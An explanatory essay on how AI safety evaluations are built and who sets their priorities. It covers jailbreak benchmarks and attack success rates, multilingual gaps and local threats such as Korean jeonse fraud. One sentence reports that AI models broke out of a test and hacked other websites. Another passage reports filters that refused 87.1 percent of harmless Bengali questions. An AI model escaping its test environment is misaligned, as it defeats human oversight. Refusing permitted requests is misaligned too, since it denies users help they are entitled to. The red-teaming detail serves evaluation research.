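# Setting AI safety evaluation priorities from local threat profiles instead of global defaults

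## What is a safety evaluation, and what would it mean to set its priorities locally?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system produces harmful outputs or takes harmful actions under stated conditions. For a chatbot, this usually means sending it thousands of harmful requests, such as for help with a fraud or a weapon, and counting how often it complies. AI companies, government institutes and independent groups run these tests, and the results inform decisions about which systems to release, buy or permit.

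Nobody can test for everything, so testing needs priorities. Commonly, designers draw up a single list of harm categories with a weight for each, called a global default, and testers apply it unchanged wherever a model is in use. The alternative is to start with a deployment, meaning a system in use in a given place, language, institution and task, and work out which threats people there face. A threat is a specific way harm could come about, with a source, a path through the system, and victims. A local threat profile is a ranked list of these threats, with rough estimates of how many people each one reaches and how badly it hurts them. The proposal is to use these profiles to decide where testing effort goes, though whether that would make anyone safer is an open question.

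### How testers build an evaluation

AILuminate, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) from the nonprofit MLCommons, is a useful example because its designers documented most of the steps. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which starts from twelve hazard categories. Five cover physical harm: violent crimes, the sexual exploitation of children, other sex-related crimes, suicide and self-harm, and weapons that kill indiscriminately. Five cover other kinds of harm: nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy breaches and intellectual property infringement. The remaining two, sexual content and specialised advice (on health or law, for instance), are hazards only in some settings. Each category has a rule that separates acceptable responses from violating ones. For example, under the rule for nonviolent crimes, which include fraud, a response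 may describe a crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it.

Testers then send prompts, or messages, to the system. The official test has 1,000 prompts for each category, 12,000 in all, and MLCommons keeps them secret so that developers cannot tune a model to pass. Half the prompts represent a naive user who asks outright, and half represent a user who knows a few excuses, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

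People are too slow to label 12,000 responses for every system, so most evaluations now use an LLM judge, a large language model that labels another model's responses as safe or unsafe. AILuminate uses several judges as a jury. Its designers trained some of them on responses that had each been labelled by a majority vote of three human raters. They also set up the jury to let as few unsafe responses through as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones.

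The last step is the score, which in AILuminate is the percentage of responses that the judges label as violating. MLCommons converts this percentage into a grade from Poor to Excellent.

Red teaming is the more aggressive relative of this procedure: testers deliberately try to make a system fail, as a hostile or careless user might. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of adversarial test prompts that draw an unsafe response:

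ASR = (unsafe responses ÷ adversarial prompts tested) × 100

Suppose a red team sends ten prompts seeking help with a rental scam. The system refuses four, answers one vaguely, makes a real attempt at two but produces nothing usable, and answers three with instructions a fraudster could follow. The attack success rate (ASR) is 30 percent if only usable help counts as unsafe, 50 percent if any real attempt counts, and 60 percent if anything short of an explicit refusal counts.

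All three readings are in use. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report that researchers have no standard definition of a successful attack, and give this as one reason they could not always reproduce published rates. In their test, the judge gives each response two marks from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful act as acceptable and one for materially helping with it. In most categories a 2 on either mark makes the response a violation, so a useless answer can still count if it treats the request as routine. Nine human reviewers who labelled the same 40 responses agreed well on the final verdict (a reliability of 0.88, where 1 is perfect) but much less well on the two marks (0.54 and 0.63). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions drawn from comparing attack success rates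 rest on comparisons between unlike things.

### Where priorities enter

Four parts of this procedure depend on a view of what matters: the list of categories, the number of prompts for each, the weight given to severity, and the score that counts as a pass.

The list of hazards is the most visible of them. AILuminate v1.0 leaves out bias. It includes medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, but the judges check only whether the response carries a disclaimer, so a response that recommends a wrong dose can pass. This is defensible for a general chatbot, since checking accuracy would take experts in every field, but it leaves out what may well be the main threat in a clinic. The standard lets users switch off specialised advice and sexual content where these pose no hazard, so they can already adapt it to their circumstances, but only by removing categories.

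The number of prompts in each category affects the overall score because the score pools all the responses. Suppose a system gives violating responses to 5 percent of prompts on nonviolent crimes and to 1 percent in each of the other eleven categories. With equal numbers of prompts per category, as in AILuminate, its overall score is 16/12, or about 1.3 percent. If nonviolent crimes instead get half of all the prompts, because this deployment's users mostly encounter fraud, the same system scores 3 percent. A buyer with a 2 percent limit would accept the system under the equal split but reject it under the other.

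AILuminate counts every violation the same regardless of severity, so help with shoplifting weighs as much as help with nerve gas. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of AI advice on medical consultations, weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24, so one severe error counts as much as three moderate ones. Its designers chose those weights by searching for values that kept the ranking of models stable. That is a reasonable statistical basis, but it is unrelated to how much the errors would harm patients at any particular hospital.

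A safety evaluation also needs a pass mark. In AILuminate, a grade of Excellent requires that at most 0.1 percent of responses be violating, which no system had achieved when version 1.0 came out. Every other grade is relative. MLCommons divides a system's score by that of a reference, the worse of the two best-scoring small open models, and grades the system Good if the ratio is between 0.5 and 1.5, Fair from 1.5 to 3, and Poor from 3 up. "Good" therefore means roughly "as safe as the best small open models of the day". A buyer learns from these grades how a system compares with its rivals, but still has to decide how much failure the system's users can tolerate.

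Ghosh and colleagues state that their taxonomy was not meant for assessing the risk of actual harm. They follow the OECD in separating a hazard (a potential source of harm) from a risk (the probability of a harmful event combined with its severity). Probability depends on place, because the same hazard can be an everyday danger in one city and nearly unknown in another. They also publish a separate grade for each hazard category, partly because hazards may differ between deployments. A buyer worried about fraud can look at the grade for nonviolent crimes instead of the overall grade, but that category also includes drug offences, arson, labour trafficking and hacking, so the buyer can't tell how a system performed on fraud alone.

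### Translating a test, adapting it, and changing what it tests

People use the word "localisation" for three different tasks, which causes much confusion. One example can illustrate all three. Suppose a test prompt in English has a user who wants help advertising a flat he does not own, so that he can collect deposits and disappear.

Direct translation puts that prompt into Korean without changing the setting. It is the cheapest kind of localisation and the most common starting point. MLCommons now offers AILuminate in English, French and Chinese, with more than 24,000 prompts per language, and for version 1.0 it let its suppliers produce the non-English sets with a mix of machine translation and human revision. Translated prompts can show whether a model's safeguards hold in another language, but they cover only the threats that the people who wrote the English originals thought of.

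Cultural adaptation keeps the harmful aim and changes the setting. In the rental example, the flat is now in Incheon, the advertisement goes on a Korean listings app and the deposit is in won, but the scam is still a man advertising a flat he does not own. The changes can be extensive. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, for Japan. Physicians, researchers and a language model revised both the conversations and the scoring criteria to suit Japanese clinics and institutions, following guidelines that distinguish 14 kinds of revision, but the cases still come from HealthBench.

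Setting priorities locally means changing which threats are evaluated, and rental fraud in South Korea is a clear example. Park (2026), in *[EXPLAINER] Jeonse*, describes jeonse, a rental system in which tenants pay no monthly rent. Instead, they give the landlord a lump sum, often 60 to 80 percent of the property's value, and get it back when the lease ends, typically after two years. This works as long as the landlord has the money. Some landlords spend it, some rent the same home to several tenants at once, and some rent out homes they have already signed over to a trust company as security for a loan. One man with about 2,700 homes in Incheon defrauded 820 renters of 58.9 billion won, about $44 million. 임 (2026), in *전세사기 피해자 누적 4만 2039명…피해주택 매입 1만 1542호*, a report in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, says that 42,039 victims have been officially recognised since a relief law took effect in June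 2023.

A chatbot could contribute to this scam in at least two ways. It could help a landlord forge a property registry entry to hide an existing mortgage. Or, without anyone misusing it, it could give a tenant who asks whether a contract looks safe sound general advice on renting that leaves out the registry check. A test written by people who had only ever rented by the month would include neither threat, however well it was translated. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the same scam.

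The jeonse fraud example shows a gap in the test's coverage, which is a weaker finding than a failure in any model. A model that refuses to help with forgery in general may also refuse this forgery. AILuminate's category of nonviolent crimes already covers fraud, and so in principle jeonse fraud, but the default gives no reason to use even one of its 1,000 prompts on it. Someone adapting the prompts who knew Korean housing well might substitute a jeonse contract without being asked, and adaptation would then begin to change the threat being tested.

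Evaluators have begun to move in this direction. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of work on languages with little digital text, describes a gradual shift away from pure translation and cites one benchmark in 14 languages whose designers started from regional regulations. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) has one list of globally recognised harms and another of region-specific norm violations that the first does not cover. The project built the second list partly from annotators' written explanations of their judgements on a pilot set. Many entries in the second list concern offence, from ignorant clichés to taboos, so it only partly overlaps with a list of threats like jeonse fraud.

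### Risks from the model and risks from its use

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo, a researcher at the think tank Research ICT Africa, distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people, mounting cyberattacks or assisting with biological weapons. Deployment risks come from what happens once an institution uses the system. Her examples are credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of finance, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, automated welfare decisions that cannot be appealed, and medical translation that fails in a language nobody tested. She argues that a model can pass every test for model risks and still do harm elsewhere, because the relationships around it have changed.

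Local priorities matter less for model risks. Help with a biological weapon is dangerous wherever the user is, and the victims may live on another continent, so a town's low ranking of the threat doesn't reduce the danger to everyone else. Local threat profiles are better suited to deployment risks, but a safety evaluation of the model can detect only some of these. Orembo mentions machine translations that turned antibiotics into insecticides, an error testers could catch with the right prompts in the right language. A profile may also rightly put a welfare office's lack of an appeals desk at the top, but a safety evaluation of the model can't detect that problem because no set of prompts would reveal it.

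### What counts as local

Much of the argument for local testing comes from people concerned with poorer countries, who hold that the defaults reflect the circumstances of those who wrote them. But the idea also applies to rich countries such as South Korea and Japan.

A locality can be a country, and for some purposes it has to be, because each country has its own laws. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), for example, is a national standard that sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. A locality can also be a language community, which may be smaller than a country or spread over many. Spanish speakers in Madrid and Mexico City have different banks, police and common frauds. Or it can be a single institution. A sexual-health clinic and a primary school on the same street might run the same model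 in the same language under the same laws, but the clinic's worst case is probably a leaked diagnosis, while the school has to worry about a child drawing the chatbot into an erotic conversation.

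## Whose threats do the default evaluations test?

A clinic and a school that run the same model can look up the same published test results, but neither had a say in what the tests cover. Critics say the people who did, mostly developers and researchers in rich countries, tested for their own worries. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that a list of AI risks may look like an objective description of a model, but somebody chose what to name and measure. That is true of any list, including a local one, so it is a weak objection on its own. A stronger objection, and one worth testing, is that these choices consistently favour the threats some people face over those faced by others.

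### What the defaults contain

AILuminate's twelve hazards mostly concern harmful text that an ordinary user might get from a chatbot. The leading AI companies' safety frameworks, which commit them to testing for dangerous capabilities, are much narrower. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three capabilities: cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, and help with biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers similar ground and adds harmful manipulation.

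Governments have set up AI safety institutes to test the most advanced models, often before release. Orembo describes similar agendas at these institutes, as well as tests of whether a model can deceive its evaluators or act autonomously in unsafe ways. The institutes depend on voluntary arrangements with companies for access to the models. Few countries in the Global South belong to the institutes' network, though Kenya takes part.

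The frameworks and the institutes therefore concentrate on model risks and largely leave out deployment risks, among which Orembo also counts discrimination and surveillance.

AILuminate also lacks some country-specific categories. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) gives the example of IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark with seven categories specific to the country. These include misinterpretation of Pancasila (the state's founding philosophy), regional separatism and supernatural beliefs, none of which appears in the MLCommons list. It is debatable whether all of these are threats to the public. A rule against separatist content might prevent violence, or it might mainly protect a government from criticism.

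### How OpenAI chooses what to test

A company tests for more than its framework covers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI plans testing by outside experts. Before a campaign, staff can use threat modelling, a structured way of identifying and ranking risks. They consider where early results suggest new capabilities, which content policies have caused trouble before, how people will probably use the system, and other context. Ideally, each area of testing comes with a statement of what the risk is, who faces it and who or what poses it.

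For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous or power-seeking behaviour. For DALL-E 3, which generates images, it gave more weight to misinformation and bias. OpenAI's illustrative list of areas is broader and includes medicine, law, elections, privacy, and bias in hiring, education and credit. Bias in credit is close to Orembo's example of credit scoring, so OpenAI does not ignore deployment risks.

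OpenAI's own staff generally make the first decisions because they know the model and have seen its early results. Outside experts can then narrow or widen the plan, and Ahmad and colleagues value their knowledge of regional politics and culture. A threat that is common in one country but unrelated to a new capability or an old policy problem may not be considered until one of those experts raises it.

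### Counting languages and harm categories

The strongest evidence of a skew comes from direct counts. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, surveyed papers from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a scholarly society for language technology research. They searched abstracts for "safe" and "safety", collected nearly 300 publications, discarded 28 percent as off-topic, and recorded by hand the languages covered in the rest.

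| Year | English only | Other languages or several | Share looking beyond English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 23% |

Over the five years, 169 of 218 papers, or 78 percent, studied only English, and half of those did not mention that they were about English. Chinese came second, appearing about a tenth as often as English. Most other languages appeared mainly in large multilingual comparisons. Afrikaans, for instance, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages.

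Yong and colleagues describe the gap as widening, and in absolute numbers it grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. But the share of papers covering languages other than English hardly changed in the last two years, and the earlier shares are based on very few papers. The field grew a lot without becoming much more or less English-centred. The survey may understate the imbalance, because Yong and colleagues chose these venues as the most linguistically diverse in the field. It may also overstate it, because their two search words may have missed multilingual work on hate speech that never uses the word "safety".

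*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* supports the same conclusion. It excluded studies that dealt only with English, but English still dominated the benchmarks, alignment methods and research on attacks.

However, language is only a rough guide to which threats a test covers. An English test could include a loan scam from Nairobi, and a Korean test could consist of translated American prompts. In the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, Mustafa and Wu looked at harm categories directly, reviewing 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026. Twenty-seven test safety, and the other ten test general ability and serve as methodological comparisons. Mustafa scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on features such as whether native speakers wrote the prompts and whether the results are broken down by language.

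A benchmark scores 0 on harm categories if its designers applied a Western list everywhere, 1 if they added local items to a Western list, and 2 if they derived the categories locally. Twelve of the 27 safety benchmarks scored 0, eight scored 1 and seven scored 2, for an average of 0.81. The lowest average, 0.44, was for coverage of dialects and of speech that mixes languages, where 18 of the 27 scored 0. Only seven of the safety benchmarks focus on languages with little digital text, compared with nine of the ten ability benchmarks. This contrast shows that material in these languages can be collected, but it is weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because the reviewers included the ability benchmarks partly for their methods.

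These scores depend on the reviewer's judgement. Wu independently re-scored twelve of the benchmarks and matched Mustafa's score exactly only 51 percent of the time. Their overall agreement was 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was highest for harm categories, at 0.71, which makes the result that matters most here one of the more reliable.

The review also shows that locally derived tests already exist for Indonesia, Bangladesh, China and several African languages, among others. Two of the seven top scorers come from Singapore, a rich country whose government has invested in AI safety.

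### Red teaming as an open search

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse sets of adversarial prompts. Twenty of them described red teaming as a search problem, in which the job is to efficiently find many different prompts that make the model fail, out of endless possible prompts. The other two saw it as detecting offensive or contradictory text.

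Hardly any of the red teamers interviewed had a particular community in mind. The interviewers found that they often left the question "risk for whom" unaddressed, assessing risks to a generic population without distinguishing groups such as teenagers or older people. None had worked with anyone outside computer science on red teaming, although one pointed out that judging instructions for making poison gas requires a professional.

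An open search still reflects the searcher's priorities, because somebody has to decide what counts as a failure. One interviewee used mostly illegal suggestions, which he considered more important than fake news about celebrities. Another, building a test about stigmas, collected them from people and papers, then kept only those that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the US. A third couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

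The man who built the stigma test described an alternative to default evaluations. He said he asks what the application is before choosing any data, because an insurance company and a customer-service agent need different tests.

Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are better evidence about public test sets than about what happens inside the laboratories.

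### Why the skew persists

Reusing old prompt sets helps this pattern persist, even if nobody intends it. Ten of the 22 interviewees built on existing data, some because little else was available and some because it let them compare their results fairly with earlier work. Those are good reasons, but reusing the prompts also meant reusing their harm categories, which the interviewees rarely challenged. Some old sets are also less varied than they look. One interviewee found that the more than 100 supposedly distinct harmful actions in BeaverTails, a popular set, were mostly rewordings of the same ones.

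The same thing happens when developers adapt benchmarks to other languages. Mustafa and Wu report that PolyGuard applied the MLCommons categories to 17 languages without checking whether the categories suited the speakers' cultures. CultureGuard replaced US Social Security numbers with Aadhaar, India's national identity number, but kept the Western categories.

Language is also a practical obstacle, because writing prompts from scratch takes a lot of work. AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages, took more than 20 institutions to build. MultiJail instead translated 315 English prompts into nine languages. But translation can remove the material on which places differ. SafetyBench, a test in Chinese and English, switched to Baidu's translator after ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content and altered some of the rest. It then dropped the whole category of sensitive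 topics because the Chinese and English answers to political questions diverged.

The choice of annotators matters too, because people can't flag a harm they don't recognise. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", used in South-East Asia as an insult for people of Asian descent who supposedly gave up their own culture for a Western one. An annotator from elsewhere might miss the insult. Eight of the 22 red teamers had people check their results, often students or colleagues, and most of the 22 mentioned no criteria for choosing annotators. Recruiting locally helps but doesn't remove the problem. AraSafe's prompts came from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors were from Egypt.

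Complaints can also influence testing, because OpenAI considers past policy problems when it plans. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Unequal risk, unequal reward*, OpenAI's user-reporting system was available only in English at the time of writing. If that limits who complains, it probably also limits which problems the next round of testing covers. But a reporting channel doesn't help if the company ignores the reports. *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* reports that Facebook's teams received at least fifteen warnings about harm in Myanmar and prioritized other things.

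Legal liability is probably a cause too, but there is less evidence for it. Companies have a reason to test for harms that could lead to fines or lawsuits, especially where laws are strict and courts enforce them. One of the red teamers assessed models against the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. Defamation and intellectual property, both common grounds for lawsuits, are two of AILuminate's twelve categories. Their inclusion is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, since defamation also hurts people who never sue.

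### Courts, regulators and a free press

Orembo takes the point about institutions further, arguing that people who write safety frameworks assume working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and connectivity, formal jobs that leave records, and a press and civil society strong enough to expose failures. In a country with those institutions, a company's report that its system makes more mistakes for one group of people might lead a journalist to publicise the problem, a regulator to investigate and a court to award damages. Without them, the report may change nothing. The same is true of voluntary commitments and laws that sort AI systems by risk level.

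Her argument also applies to individual test rules. AILuminate's disclaimer rule for medical and legal advice makes more sense if the user can then see a doctor or a lawyer. For *Building LLMs?*, Popken and Raman (2026) interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about how language models are used in law, education and journalism. They found that where institutions were already overstretched, people had started to use the models in place of lawyers, teachers and journalists. A disclaimer does little for someone who asked a chatbot because no lawyer was available, so a test for that deployment would have to check the advice itself.

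Orembo concludes that African countries need their own capacity to produce safety evidence. Since all 54 countries are unlikely to build sophisticated institutes of their own, she proposes a regional one under the African Union.

### From missing tests to actual harm

The counts and interviews show skewed coverage. Critics also infer that the skew leads to more harm in neglected places, but this requires that the model fail on an untested threat, that people encounter the failure, and that nothing else catch it in time. Economists have studied a similar causal chain in agricultural research aimed at rich countries' pests.

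The mistranslated medicines are an example of the first step. Orembo attributes it to the *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published on 1 July 2026. Chandran (2026) gives more details in *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere*, an article for the news outlet Rest of World. The language was Tigrinya, which about 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translations for patients rendered the intravenous antibiotics they had received as insecticides. They also rendered smallpox as syphilis and gonorrhoea as diabetes.

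These errors are serious, and Orembo says that tests of frontier models rarely include the languages in which they occur. But we can't infer from a few bad translations how often the systems fail or how many patients are harmed. A fair estimate would also have to account for what the clinic would do without the system, which might be to manage with no translator.

There are reasons to expect more failures. In tests with MultiJail, models gave harmful responses about three times as often in languages with little digital text as in languages with plenty of it. According to *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026), people in the Global South often use models off the shelf, with safety filters that developers designed in English. Popken and Raman argue that using models for more complex and valuable work raises both the likelihood and the severity of harm. But their interviewees in South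 America, sub-Saharan Africa, Asia, the Middle East and North Africa were generally positive about the effects on their communities, while those in Europe, North America and Oceania were more cautious.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) provides the best evidence against the inference. It covers 61 model configurations, ten languages and 1.9 million responses. Twenty-two configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little digital text. The analysis also suggests that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. If so, a model that refuses the harms on a default list may well refuse many that the list leaves out, and gaps in coverage matter less.

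But the prompts in that study came from MultiJail, so English speakers wrote the originals. The results are good evidence about how refusals carry over between languages, but weaker evidence about threats missing from English lists. They also provide little evidence about the insecticide error, because a model shouldn't refuse a patient's request for a translation.

Refusing harmless requests also causes harm. Some filters block text that is statistically unfamiliar to a model, on the theory that attacks look unusual. In a test that Mustafa and Wu cite, these filters blocked 87.1 percent of harmless questions in Bengali. Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks systematically measure this kind of mistake, so a model can look safe in Bengali while refusing too many harmless questions to be useful.

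The developers' priorities are still reasonable. Biological weapons concern everyone, and places with few hospital beds would probably suffer most from an engineered pathogen. Chandran's own article opens with a frontier risk. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI voluntarily paused the training of a model over safety concerns, weeks after its models had broken out of a test and hacked other websites. The case for a fixed global minimum rests on threats like these. Testing for them also takes rare expertise, so an Eritrean clinic would gain little from repeating the work and much more from checking whether its translation software confuses antibiotics with insecticides.

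## What do failed technology transfers show about priorities set elsewhere?

Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether technology designed in rich countries works for people elsewhere. In farming, they have measured how much people lose when research focuses on other people's problems. Critics of AI testing mostly have to infer such losses.

The usual name for the problem is inappropriate technology. In *Small Is Beautiful* (1973), the economist E. F. Schumacher called for an "intermediate technology", cheaper and simpler than Western factory equipment but more productive than traditional tools. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) traces the academic version of the idea through Frances Stewart's work in the 1970s to two later models. In Basu and Weil's model (1998), the newest techniques need more capital than poor countries can spare, which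 slows their growth. In Acemoglu and Zilibotti's model (2001), inventors in rich countries design for the skilled workers around them, so a country with fewer skilled workers gets less out of the same machine, even if the machine is free.

The rival view is that the best knowledge works almost anywhere. If so, poor countries mainly need to remove whatever stops people from adopting it, and it hardly matters who developed it or why.

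### Corn rootworm and maize stalk borer

Farming is a good test of these views because pests vary by region and scientists record where they live. In the United States, the corn rootworm damages so much maize that it is known as the "Billion-Dollar Bug". Seed companies have responded with genetically modified maize that is toxic to rootworms and harmless to other animals. That precision helps in Iowa, but it makes the seed less useful where the main pest is different. The maize stalk borer, which is endemic to sub-Saharan Africa, destroys an estimated 10 percent of Kenya's maize every year, and the modified varieties control it less well. According to a commentary from CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, the large biotech companies have not targeted the borer.

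One pair of insects could be a coincidence. Moscona and Sastry (2025), in *Inappropriate Technology*, checked whether the pattern holds across the world's crops. They started from a compendium that records, for every known crop pest and disease, which countries it lives in and which plants it attacks. (They count viruses, bacteria, fungi and parasitic plants along with insects, and "pest" here covers them all.) For each crop and each pair of countries, they then calculated a mismatch:

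mismatch = 1 − (pests found in both countries ÷ √(pests in country A × pests in country B))

Suppose country A has nine maize pests and country B has sixteen, and six of these live in both. The square root of 9 × 16 is 12, so the mismatch is 1 − 6/12, or 0.5. The mismatch is 0 when two countries have identical pests and 1 when they share none. If all nine of A's pests also lived in B, the mismatch would still be 0.25, because B would have seven pests that A lacks.

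The formula counts species, so it gives a pest that takes a tenth of the harvest the same weight as one that farmers barely notice. It also gives the same distance from A to B as from B to A, so any disadvantage to one of them has to come from where the research happens.

### Who works on which pests

Moscona and Sastry measured research effort by counting the agricultural patents that mention a pest by name. In slides on the same project, Moscona (2023) reports that a country's inventors hold an average of 1.7 patents for each pest that lives in their country and 0.1 for each pest that doesn't. Inventors focus on local pests, and far more inventors work in the United States than in most other countries, so the worldwide patent totals are weighted toward pests found there.

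| Where the pest lives | Patents per pest, worldwide |
|---|---|
| In the US, and possibly elsewhere | 57.2 |
| Not in the US | 11.1 |
| Only in the US | 42.1 |
| Only in India | 1.9 |
| Only in Brazil | 1.0 |

The first two rows could be misleading because a pest found in the US may also be found in many other countries with their own inventors. The last three rows compare only pests found in a single country, and the gap there is even wider. A pest found only in the US has about 22 times as many patents as one found only in India.

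Inventors can neglect Indian farmers without meaning to. In Moscona and Sastry's model, they find it easier to work on local conditions because the test fields, the genetic material and the people who know the pest are nearby. The red teamers similarly built on old prompt sets because little else was available.

### What mismatch does to seeds and harvests

A skew in patents would do little harm if the resulting seeds worked everywhere. To test whether they do, Moscona and Sastry obtained records of legal protection for new plant varieties from the international body that oversees it. Each variety has a unique identifier, so they could follow a seed from the country that first introduced it to every other country where it was later registered. The most cautious estimate in their 2022 draft is that differences in pests reduce these transfers by 30 percent for the median crop and pair of countries.

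The loss comes almost entirely from mismatch with the countries that lead in developing new varieties. When the country of origin was one of the top three producers of new varieties for a crop, the effect of mismatch was roughly 30 times the baseline estimate. Outside the top three, the effect could not be distinguished from zero. A country therefore loses little by having different pests from most of the world, provided that it has the same pests as the leading producers.

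Countries also produce less of the crops for which their pests differ most from those in the leading countries. An increase of one standard deviation in this mismatch lowers production of the crop by 0.43 standard deviations.

Poverty, bad governance and distance from the research frontier could also hold back both seed imports and harvests, but they would affect all of a country's crops. Moscona and Sastry therefore compared crops within the same pair of countries to see whether fewer varieties cross the border for the crops whose pests differ most. They also accounted for how many varieties of each crop the exporting country produces and how readily the importing country takes up new varieties of that crop from anywhere.

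For harvests, the harder problem is that a mismatched place may simply be a bad place to grow the crop. Moscona and Sastry controlled for the yield that an agronomic model from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization predicts from geography, and separately for a long list of ecological features and the direct damage each pest does. They also compared states within India and within Brazil, which rules out explanations based on anything common to a crop across a whole country. Finally, they reran the analysis with each country in the world in place of the research leaders. The effects for countries other than the leaders centred on zero. If mismatch merely reflected odd or difficult conditions, mismatch with Bolivia should have predicted poor harvests about as well as mismatch with the United States.

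The most persuasive evidence probably comes from two periods when the location of research changed but local ecology did not. In the 1960s and 1970s, the Green Revolution shifted plant breeding towards certain tropical regions. Farmers in places with pests like those around the new breeding centres then adopted more modern varieties and grew more of the crops concerned. Since 1990, as American biotechnology has expanded, production has grown more in places whose pests resemble those of the United States. Anyone who attributes these differences to poor soil or bad government would have to explain why the advantage moved each time the research did.

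The main weakness is that the seed data omit many African countries, which are central to the argument, because they don't offer legal protection for plant varieties. Moscona and Sastry partly filled this gap with data on the introduction of improved varieties in sub-Saharan Africa and household surveys from eight African countries. They found that mismatch reduced both the introduction of varieties and farmers' use of them.

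### How much of the gap it explains

The 2025 version estimates that inappropriate technology explains 15 to 20 percent of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries. The 2022 draft estimated that it explains 15 percent of the gap between countries at the 75th and 25th percentiles of productivity. The draft also estimated that inappropriate technology reduces average global productivity by 58 percent. These two figures measure different effects. If every country's farmers lost the same share of their output to inappropriate technology, average productivity could be far below its potential while the gaps between countries stayed the same.

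Both of the draft's figures depend on a hypothetical scenario in which researchers know as much about neglected pests as about the leaders' pests. Moscona and Sastry call the scenario intentionally extreme and the results suggestive. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Even if priorities set elsewhere account for 20 percent of the differences, which is a large effect for a single mechanism, the other 80 percent have other causes. So when a technology fails in a poor country, it still makes sense to suspect another cause first.

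### Projects that failed for other reasons

Cleaner cookstoves are a well-known example. For *Up in Smoke* (2016), Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone ran a large randomised trial in India of a stove that had cut smoke in laboratory tests. Smoke inhalation fell at first in households that received one, but the benefit had disappeared by the second year, and the researchers found no improvement in health over four years. The immediate causes were that households used the stoves irregularly and often incorrectly, and didn't maintain them. The designers had picked a real problem, since smoke from cooking fires harms the people who breathe it. But the laboratory tests measured how the stove performed when it was well maintained and used correctly, which was a poor predictor of how it would perform in a village kitchen after two years.

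Peru's experience with One Laptop per Child, a project to give schoolchildren cheap, sturdy computers, looks more like a case of wrong priorities. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia et al., 2017) compared 318 rural primary schools, some of which had been randomly chosen to receive the laptops. The programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18. After 15 months, the children's scores in mathematics and language were no better, though there were inconclusive signs of gains in general cognitive skills. The children had received the laptops and used them, so a lack of computers was probably not what had held back their scores.

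Incentives can determine whether a technology helps. Adhvaryu, Gade and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Incentives and the Returns to Technology Adoption*, tested a workplace technology alone and with incentives for personnel managers to communicate well with workers. The technology alone had no effect. With the incentives, productivity rose by 5 percent, absenteeism fell by 13 percent and workers earned 3 percent more, because managers responded more and workers reported more of the problems they saw in production. The technology was the same in both groups, so its design can't explain the difference. In a grimmer case, Facebook received warnings from Myanmar but changed little in response.

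People sometimes reject or abandon a technology that works because it was offered at the wrong time or because they expected the wrong things from it. Acemoglu and colleagues cite experiments in western Kenya in which farmers passed up fertiliser that looked profitable, but bought it when offered free delivery for a short time just after the harvest. *How misinformation and mismatched expectations reduce adoption of improved seeds* (Miehe, Nabwire and colleagues, 2025) describes farmers who switch to improved seed believing they will need less of other inputs, then give it up when the promised gains don't appear.

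Local organizations can also set priorities that don't fit local needs. An economist writing on a World Bank blog describes crop breeders in a developing country whose varieties don't match what farmers want. She attributes this partly to a lack of competition, since breeders in informal or incomplete seed markets can keep producing unsuitable varieties without losing business.

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often each cause is to blame, because researchers don't choose projects at random and famous failures attract more attention than ordinary successes. They do show that we need evidence before blaming a failure on where the project was designed. A safety evaluation that has no effect in Nairobi might cover the wrong threats, but it might equally cover the right ones and go to someone who has no reason to read it.

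### Institutions that copy a form

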